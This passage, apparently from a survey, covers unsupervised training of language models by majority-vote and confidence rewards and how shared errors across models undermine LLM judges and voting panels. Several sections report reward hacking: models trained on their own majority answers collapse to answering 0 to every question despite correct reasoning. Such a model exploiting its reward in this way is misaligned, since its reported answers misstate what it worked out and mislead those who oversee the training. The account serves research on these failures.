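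Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on responses altered to manipulate the evaluation. It ranked pairs of faithful responses above pairs with a problematic response 70–77% of the time, compared with 54–67% for judges. Their guarantee covers only participants that distort or withhold what they know, so participants could still raise their scores by all adding the same useless material.

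## Training on the majority answer of a model's own samples

Peer prediction needs several participants and an expert. A simpler method is to ask one model the same question many times and treat its most common answer as correct. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency, as a way to choose an answer without any training. Since 2025, researchers have also trained models by rewarding them for giving their own most common answer. This often makes the models better at mathematics at first, but with long enough training their answers usually become more uniform and less accurate.

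### From a vote to a reward

Wang and colleagues showed the model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning, then drew 40 solutions to each question and took the most common final answer. They expected correct solutions to agree more often than faulty ones, because a hard problem often has several routes to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. With the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% for a single solution to 74.4% for the majority answer. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%.

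Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the solution, adjusted for length, made almost no difference, because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. Counting answers therefore gave information that the probability of a single solution didn't contain. Majority voting needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers.

In *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, the model trains on the test questions without their answers. In one step on the pencil problem, the software samples 64 solutions from the model, finds the most common final answer and keeps 32 of the solutions for training. Suppose the most common answer is 5, and 16 of the 32 solutions end in 5. Those 16 get a reward of 1 and the other 16 get 0.

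The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, both 0.5 here. Each solution ending in 5 therefore gets +1 and becomes more probable when the weights are updated, while every other solution gets −1 and becomes less probable. If 4 had won the vote, the update would have made the correct solutions less probable. If all the solutions agree, they all get zero and the question has no direct effect on the weights. The next step draws new solutions from the updated model and holds a new vote.

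The table gives accuracy before and after training on each benchmark. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
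| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

When trained on its own majority answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did nearly as well on MATH-500 as when trained on the correct answers to the same questions. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gaps for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 80.4% on MATH-500 with majority answers and 90.8% with correct ones, and 22.1% and 62.7% respectively on AIME 2024. The AIME gap probably overstates the difference in ability, because a model trained on 30 questions with their answers can memorise them.

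Most of the rewards can be correct even when the majority answer is usually wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct on 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. The model's wrong answers varied so much that, even when the majority answer was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0. *TTRL* calls this a "lucky hit" and counts it among the reasons the method works.

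However, when the majority answer is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues think this limits what the model can learn. In their AIME run, the majority answer's share of the samples grew much faster than it did with golden labels. Accuracy levelled off around step 125, soon after that share reached its maximum.

Other methods reward the model's confidence in its own text instead of taking a vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compares several of them. One reward is the probability of the whole solution. Another rewards low entropy at each token, which means the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. A third, self-certainty, measures how far those probabilities are from being equal. These rewards don't require comparable answers, but some of them favour short or repetitive text. If every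 token has a probability of 0.9, a solution of ten tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of a hundred tokens about 0.00003, so rewarding probability encourages very short solutions. Rewarding low average entropy encourages repetition, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

### How the leading answer takes over

He and colleagues show that all these rewards sharpen the preferences the model already has. For the majority-vote reward, the calculation is short. Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, so the first answer wins the vote. Let pᵢ be the starting probability of answer i, qᵢ its new probability and rᵢ its reward. Training aims to maximise

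Σᵢ qᵢrᵢ − β Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from it. At the best set of probabilities, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't increase the total. This means that rᵢ − β log(qᵢ / pᵢ) must be the same for every answer, which gives

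qᵢ = pᵢ exp(rᵢ / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's probability by e², or 7.39, before division by Z. The first answer goes from 0.40 to 2.96, the other two stay at 0.35 and 0.25, and Z is 3.56. The new probabilities are 83%, 10% and 7%, whichever answer is correct. If the second answer is correct, training has cut the model's accuracy on this question from 35% to 10%. The reward also multiplies the probability of every solution with the winning answer by the same factor, so it doesn't favor sound reasoning over faulty reasoning that reaches the same answer.

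He and colleagues then use the result of each round as the starting model for the next. The odds of the first answer grow by a factor of 7.39 each time:

| Rounds | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

If the penalty were always measured from the original model instead, the probabilities would stop at 83%, 10% and 7%, however many rounds followed. The difference hardly matters in practice because the penalty's weight is usually tiny. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses a weight of 0.001, which would let the leading answer take almost all the probability in either case.

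Real training takes longer than three rounds because each update moves the model only part of the way. The calculation also assumes that the same answer wins every vote. With a lead as narrow as 40% to 35%, the second answer will sometimes win when the sample is small, so chance in the early votes could decide which answer comes to dominate.

An experiment by He and colleagues shows sharpening on individual questions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

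### Gains that rise and then fall

Sharpening helps when the model's most common answer is usually right, so accuracy can rise quickly at first. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on other problems. For two of the training sets, its best accuracy matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. With the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then fell sharply, while a model trained with the correct answers kept improving. At its peak, the majority-vote model reached 75% of that model's final performance.

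The reward jumped at the same time as the fall, so it gave no warning. The model's divergence from its starting point also jumped then, and a developer could monitor that without golden labels. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, using a small labelled set to find the peak. This works, but the method is then no longer fully unsupervised.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, solution probability and two versions of entropy. They adjusted the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of samples, but nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Their most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority vote. The probability reward led to very short answers and the entropy rewards to repetitive ones, as one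 would expect from their formulas.

The time of collapse depended largely on the starting model, in particular on how well its confidence matched its accuracy. With majority-vote training, Llama 3.1 8B's reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those from golden labels, collapsed by step 40. Qwen2.5-1.5B's was near zero by step 200, but that of a Qwen version already trained on reasoning examples stayed above 80% throughout the run. Batch size and the number of samples also changed the timing, but the models collapsed in roughly the same order.

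He and colleagues use this to test how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. They define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Accuracy can fall that low because a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a reward of 1 every time instead of 0. With settings that speed up the collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from training with golden labels. Testing all seven used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs. Computing reward accuracy as He and colleagues define it requires golden labels, although they say the test needs none.

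Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also found that the starting model matters. Among the models they tested, majority-vote rewards gave lasting improvements only for those already trained on a large amount of mathematics. The method worked for Llama 3.2 3B after they first trained it on written-out reasoning, and worked better still with extra training on mathematical text. But they kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so this training gave the model some information about correctness before the unsupervised stage.

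### When a small dataset is safe

The number of training problems also affects whether a model collapses. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 128 or fewer problems and led to collapse with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512. The model trained on 32 problems diverged about half as much from its starting point as the one trained on 512. He and colleagues suggest that it learns those particular answers without changing its general behaviour much. This may be why test-time training works, since test sets are often small. Training on 40 AMC problems improved results on AMC and AIME without a collapse.

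A further experiment used 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the majority answers on these problems was correct, and the model had become more confident in them. Even so, its accuracy on AMC and AIME improved.

Training on a small dataset is therefore safe for the model's general ability, but the answers to the questions in it may still be wrong. That might be acceptable to someone who wants a model that is better at mathematics, but someone who trains on a few dozen hard questions to find out their answers could end up with wrong answers that the model gives confidently.

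### The model that answered 0

Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can earn the highest possible reward by giving the same answer to every question, because its samples then always agree. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned that a model could exploit the majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model answered 0 to every question. One problem asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly calculated 68.4 grams (0.2 moles at 342 grams per mole), then gave 0 as its final answer. Another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction proportional to its speed. The model's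 reasoning contained the correct formula, τ₀/k, but its final answer was again 0. Both solutions received the full reward because all the other samples also ended in 0.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a second case, in which majority voting led a model to answer 0 after a series of correct steps. In these examples the model could still solve the problem and training had changed only its final answer, so a reader could have recovered the solution from the reasoning. That isn't always possible, since the collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues wrote essentially random tokens before its standard answer.

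The sharpening calculation doesn't predict this outcome. If 68.4 is the most common answer to the sugar problem, sharpening should make it more common. But all questions share the same weights, so an update that makes 0 more likely on one question can also make it more likely on others. Once 0 starts winning some votes it used to lose, further training can make it still more common, much as in the collapse that Shrivastava and colleagues saw with repeated self-labelling.

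Several methods try to prevent this. *Co-rewarding* uses the vote on a rephrased question to reward answers to the original, and vice versa. This was more stable than ordinary voting on both versions, although a model that always answered 0 would still get the full reward. Zhang and colleagues reward solutions whose intermediate steps already make their own final answer more likely than the answers from other samples. A solution that works out 68.4 but ends in 0 should score badly, as long as some other sample ends in 68.4. If every sample ends in 0, their formula gives the maximum consistency score because there is no other answer to compare. They add an exploration bonus to keep the answers varied. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with external tools. This can stop a popular mistake from gaining votes, but only where such a check exists.

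If training makes a model give the same answer to every question, the failure is easy to notice without golden labels, because a sugar problem and a wheel problem shouldn't both have the answer 0. It would be much harder to notice if training sharpened the model towards a different plausible mistake on each question.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Because a model uses the same weights for every problem, training on some problems can also improve its answers to others. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 problems. After majority-vote training, its individual answers were right 83.4% of the time. If training had only made the model give its original majority answers more often, accuracy couldn't have risen above 66.4%. He et al. also trained a model on six problems, one at a time, on which the solution with the highest reward was mostly wrong.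 Its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right.

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain such gains by looking at the whole batch of questions used for each update. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own contribution made up less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's output on its own question, and matters mainly if errors from many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

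A simplified example shows how errors can cancel. Suppose correct labels for a batch of 256 questions would each push the model 1 unit in the same direction, for a total of 256 units. The majority vote is wrong on 77 of the questions, and each wrong vote adds an error of 3 units. If these errors point in unrelated directions, their combined size is about 3 × √77, or 26 units. If they all point the same way, it is 3 × 77, or 231 units, almost as large as the useful push. In a batch four times the size, the useful push and the combined shared errors would both be four times as large, while the combined unrelated errors would only double.

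Wilson and colleagues tested this on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the cosine between updates, which is 1 when two updates point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For Qwen3-1.7B, two updates from golden labels on different questions had a cosine of 0.84, and replacing one of them with a majority-vote update gave 0.83. After a correction for the noise from using different questions, the cosine between majority-vote and golden-label updates was 1, within the margin of error, on all five models.

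They also introduced errors into the golden rewards. Reversing 20% of them at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing 20% by a shared rule, which penalised the longest correct solutions and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, reduced the cosine to 0.29. When about 30% were reversed by this rule, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

Rahman and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of error by replacing some golden answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. The Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Llama models, and Qwen on less familiar graph problems, did noticeably worse at 50%. Errors on separate questions can therefore largely cancel out, but more so in some models than in others.

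Wilson and colleagues found evidence of both sharpening and real improvement in their own training runs. The starting model, Qwen3-4B, had a wrong majority answer on 66 difficult problems that weren't in the training data. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as new samples from the starting model would produce. On all of MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points gained with golden labels. It raised the accuracy of the majority among 64 answers by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 with golden labels. Most of the benefit of majority-vote training therefore came from giving the existing majority answer more reliably, and golden labels were better at correcting that answer.

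The evidence about the direction of updates is also incomplete. Wilson and colleagues compared updates only on questions where the model's samples included both right and wrong answers, which for Qwen3-4B meant 164 of 256. This excludes questions where every sample is wrong. On those questions, GRPO with golden labels has nothing to reinforce, but majority voting can still reward the most common wrong answer.

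The training runs were short and used a single model, from a family that other researchers have found to improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Over nine steps, the errors from different steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so they accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that updates can match at each step and still lead to different models. Their results fit the early gains in the other experiments but don't rule out a collapse after hundreds of steps. A tendency to answer 0 is an extreme example of an error that pushes in the same direction on every question.

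### From mathematics to facts

Mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well because wrong calculations can end in many different numbers, and a technique that helps with one problem often helps with others. Learning the capital of Australia, by contrast, does not help someone name the capital of Turkey. Improvements may therefore not spread between many factual questions as they do between mathematics problems.

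The results on science questions are weaker, as this would suggest. Across the six models in *TTRL*'s main comparison, training changed accuracy on GPQA by between −1.4 and +4.9 points, compared with gains of 7 to 40 points on MATH-500. GPQA isn't a clean test of factual knowledge, because its questions also require difficult reasoning. With only four options, wrong answers are also more likely to coincide. Longer factual answers have the opposite problem, since two correct answers may not match if they use different words. A method from He and colleagues groups answers by meaning instead of requiring an exact match, but a popular misconception would still form the largest group.

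Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney in 55% of its samples and Canberra in 40%. With the penalty from the earlier example, one round of training would reduce Canberra's share to 9%. Such errors may also be less likely to cancel out than mistakes in arithmetic. A model that tends to name a country's most famous city would answer Sydney for Australia, Istanbul for Turkey and Toronto for Canada, and rewarding each answer would strengthen the same habit. Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote rewards to fail on widely shared misconceptions for this reason, but their experiments covered only mathematics.

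## Errors that language models share

In tests of dozens or hundreds of language models, different models often chose the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. So if one model keeps answering that the capital of Australia is Sydney, asking other models helps only if they don't make the same mistake.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate at 90.5%, and Command R the least at 57.7%. The majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, which is 19 fewer questions than Gemini alone got right.

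The models' average accuracy was about 75%. If their mistakes had been independent, more than half of the models would have been right on about 98% of the questions. But the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which concentrated the wrong votes on one option. The vote was still more accurate than 11 of the 15 models, which makes it a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best.

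At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence that the models collectively know the answers, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues take the figure to mean that the models do collectively know the answers, but that no unsupervised rule can recover them. The second conclusion doesn't follow either, because the only rule they tested was majority voting.

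### Agreement when both models are wrong

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures shared error only on questions that both models in a pair missed, by counting how often they gave the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

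Pairs of models from the same company agreed on their mistakes more often, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, confirmed the trend with a measure called CAPA:

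(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the chance that answers drawn from the two models' probabilities would match. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models with the same accuracies would match if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly, their expected agreement is 41.3%. If they agree 60% of the time, CAPA is 0.32. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

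These similarities distort the scores that models give each other. A judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct and the right answer as incorrect. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even among equally accurate models. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

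### Allowing for difficulty

Models may fail on the same questions only because those questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) examines this with results from 72 models on questions in 57 subjects. The correlations between models' errors shrank sharply when the statistical analysis allowed difficulty to vary by question, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues, by contrast, found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why better models make more similar mistakes.

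If researchers estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, a question that most models get wrong because of a shared misconception looks very difficult, and correcting for difficulty removes the shared error they wanted to measure. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoids this by measuring difficulty through disagreement among 100 people. Dividing the questions into three levels of difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between a panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. With ten levels, difficulty explained between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset.

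Someone deciding whether to trust a vote among models needs to know the total correlation between their errors, although separating question difficulty from other causes can help explain it. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows why, using rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. When several copies of one model answered the same question, their deviations from that model's average answer were practically unrelated. Averaging more copies would therefore remove the random part of the error, but not the model's average error on the question. These average errors had a correlation of about 0.65 between different models.

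### Nine judges, about two votes

The effective number of votes expresses correlation in terms of panel size. Suppose n judges are equally accurate, and the errors of each pair have correlation ρ. If σ² is the variance of one judge's error, the variance of the panel's average error is

(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For m independent judges it would be σ² / m. The two are equal when

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

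Nine judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.44 therefore count as 9 / 4.52, or 1.99, independent votes. Adding more judges can't raise this number above 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 here.

Kohli measured these correlations for nine models from seven model families. In three of the tests, the models judged how short texts relate to each other, for example whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The golden label was the majority answer of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two replies. Each test had 1,000 items:

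| Test | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge | Simulated independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because the gold label is only the majority opinion. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

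The effective number of votes describes how much a panel's average varies, so it can't be converted directly into accuracy. It also uses only correlations between pairs of models, which don't determine how often all the models are wrong at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and their errors are uncorrelated in every pair. If the errors are fully independent, all three are wrong 12.5% of the time. If the number of wrong models is always odd, with each possible combination equally likely, all three are wrong 25% of the time. If the number is always even, they are never all wrong.

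*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measures how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. This rate limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers, including voting. All 67 models tested failed on 5.2% of 330 problems from MATH-500, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. The accuracy ceiling was therefore 94.8%, and the best single model scored 83.6%.

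These figures may partly reflect how the answers were graded. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than many of those tested, reached 89.3% with majority-vote training, so it is odd that the best of the 67 models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did worse. The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems.

How often models all fail on the same question also depends on the question format. On 79 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, the models never all failed on the same question. When Chen removed the options, they all failed on 10 of the 79. A model can guess the right answer from four options, so a large group rarely fails completely. Five language models graded the free-form answers, and their errors could be correlated as well. Models that all fail on a question don't necessarily agree, since they may give different wrong answers.

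### Where the errors come from

The evidence of shared errors is strongest for models with a common origin. On Helm, a Llama 3.2 vision model and a related Llama 3.1 text model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. In Berti-Equille's experiments, described below, agents built on the same base model often formed a large group with similar answers.

Shared training text is a plausible reason that models from different companies make the same errors, but this is conjecture. Kim and colleagues explained between a third and three-fifths of the variation in shared errors with features such as developer, accuracy and size, but they didn't compare training data. Goel and colleagues' results across developers are consistent with models learning the same mistakes from the same web pages, but also with good models making most of their errors on hard questions.

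Models may share errors because they were trained on other models' output, though this too is a conjecture. It might explain why a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, but one could be a version of the other, or both could have learned from a third.

Popular misconceptions appear to contribute to shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports how often two models both accept a false claim. Adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, the rate was 21.0% on TruthfulQA, which targets misconceptions, and 13.3% on average across five datasets. But the rate was nearly as high, 20.7%, on RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another, so misconceptions can't be the only major cause.

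Models also share biases in how they answer. Before the adjustment, the average rate in Gorbett and colleagues' tests was 30.2%, because the models accepted too many claims of every kind. In Kohli's main test, the judges tended to label items "contradiction" when people didn't. These errors made up 51% of the mistakes on items that all nine judges missed, although only 16.5% of the gold labels were "contradiction".

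Similar training methods could produce such habits. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step raised the correlation of their errors from 0.39 to 0.46, which suggests that the judges may also reason in similar ways. Neither result shows that training methods are the cause.

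Finally, some shared errors come from flaws in the questions. Two of the ten hardest Colombian questions referred to a resolution that the models hadn't been given, and one depended on a court ruling from after their training. Another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Manrique and colleagues classified a further question, which every model missed, as ambiguous. In the study of numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%. Faulty questions can therefore explain some of the most striking failures, but not most shared error.

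### More varied models

Choosing models from different companies does little to reduce shared error. In Kohli's main test, the correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different ones. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar pair. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

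Gorbett and colleagues explain why lower correlation may do little to prevent two models from accepting the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, they jointly accept 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the joint rate to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers the joint rate to 6.8%.

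They tested this with 15 models from five families, using supervised probes to get each model's verdict. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second kind of probe they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Reading activations instead of written answers helped more, reducing shared false acceptances from 13.3% to 9.1%. Almost all of this reduction came from higher accuracy, because the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers.

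Adding a different but weaker model can make a vote worse. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On average, the majority vote was 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. But when the models were about equally good, a varied group beat repeated samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points, and did better in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500 the gain was 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

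Differences between models may be more useful when one model learns from another's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, and the larger models improved more when the two made different mistakes. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the larger model's improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after they allowed for the difference in accuracy.

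### Weighting votes by dependence

If several models always answer alike, a vote can count them as one. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tried this with 13 agents built on five base models. Six used the same small Llama model and differed only in their prompts, sampling or access to retrieved text. Each of the six got a sixth of a vote, so together they counted as much as one agent with its own base model.

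On 160 questions from the MMLU benchmark, the weights raised accuracy from 62.4%, with an ordinary vote, to 71.6%. On 10,000 questions the gain was smaller, from 67.4% to 70.7%. The method of Dawid and Skene, which estimates each agent's reliability from the pattern of agreement, scored 50.0% on the 160 questions. The six Llama agents agreed with one another so often that the method rated them the most reliable, although they were the least accurate.

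The weights helped on MMLU because the largest group was also the weakest. Berti-Equille repeated the test with hundreds of smaller sets of agents. When the largest group was weaker than the others, weighting beat an ordinary vote in 98% of randomly chosen sets. When the largest group was the most accurate, weighting did worse than an ordinary vote in 84% of them, because it discounted votes that were mostly right. Neither of two statistics calculated without labels reliably distinguished these cases.

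Measuring dependence by shared mistakes fails when the dependent group is the majority. Without reference answers, the method has to infer which answers are mistakes, and the majority's answers look correct. In tests with an added group that always gave the same wrong answer, weights based on shared mistakes failed, while weights based on shared answers or known base models still worked.

On MMLU, using just 20 labelled questions to choose the single best agent gave 80.5% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for the weighted vote. Known outcomes also helped in Douven's forecasting study, where they made combining models worthwhile. A logistic regression, which only learns a weight for each model, did about as well there as a neural network, so Douven attributes the gain to weighting varied forecasts suitably.

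More elaborate weighting can't improve a panel's accuracy much when nearly all the judges share an error. In Kohli's tests, weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid and Skene's method lowered it to 70.7%.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Drazen Prelec's "surprisingly popular" rule chooses the answer that is more common than predicted, so it can choose a minority answer. It uses the same answers and forecasts as the Bayesian Truth Serum.

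Suppose 65% of participants say that the capital of Australia is Sydney and 35% say Canberra. Those who say Sydney expect 90% of the group to agree with them. Those who say Canberra know that the mistake is common, so they expect 75% to say Sydney. The average prediction is about 85% for Sydney and 15% for Canberra. Canberra is much more common than predicted, so it is selected as the answer even though most participants got the question wrong.

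The rule works only if some participants know the right answer and know that others will get it wrong. If every model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the rule cannot select Canberra, whatever the models forecast. Language models may also be poor at predicting one another's answers, or may all make the same wrong forecast.

Berti-Equille tested two related methods, ISP and OW-I, which use statistics on how agents' answers relate to each other. On MMLU they scored 63.9% and 58.7%, neither significantly better than an ordinary vote's 62.4%. On TruthfulQA, where such a method would be most useful, they scored 52.6% and 55.3%, well below the vote's 65.0%. These poor results are a reason for caution about Prelec's rule, but they don't test it directly, because the methods estimated the relationships from the answers alone and never asked an agent to forecast the others' answers.

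### Checking against outside sources

An outside source can correct mistakes that models share. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) had three small models judge factual claims, some with an altered number or name. They then gave the same models trusted reference texts. Among false claims that GPT-4o could detect without help, the share that all three models accepted fell from 15.9% to zero for altered numbers and from 3.1% to zero for altered names.

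This check was easy because the references directly contradicted the altered claims. On scientific claims with less closely matched evidence, the number that all three models wrongly accepted still fell from 10 out of 190 to zero, though the models' individual errors remained somewhat correlated.

The sources also have to contain the relevant evidence. With a simple keyword search that retrieved one sentence per claim, majority votes accepted 1.6% of the false scientific claims, down from 21.1%, but also only 29.5% of the true ones, down from 59.5%. The search found relevant evidence for 30% of the false claims, so the models may have rejected many claims simply because the retrieved text didn't support them.

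References can make models more likely to miss contradictions within a claim. When Zhou and Lin tested self-contradictory claims, the models wrongly accepted 13.8% of them with references and 1.3% without. An incorrect source could also lead every model to the same error.

### When agreement is reliable

Agreement often remains useful even when models share many errors. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were right on 90.9% of the items they all agreed on and 63.1% of the rest. Unanimity was therefore a good way to find labels that were more likely to be correct. But the judges were still wrong on 9.1% of unanimous items, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02%.

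Agreement between models can be strong evidence against some kinds of error, such as altered names, but almost no evidence against others, such as altered numbers. Without references, Zhou and Lin's three models unanimously accepted 39.4% of true claims and 3.5% of claims with an altered name. In an equal mixture of the two, about 92% of the claims they all accepted would be true. For altered numbers, the models unanimously accepted 27.3% of true claims and 20.1% of false ones, so only about 58% of the accepted claims in an equal mixture would be true.

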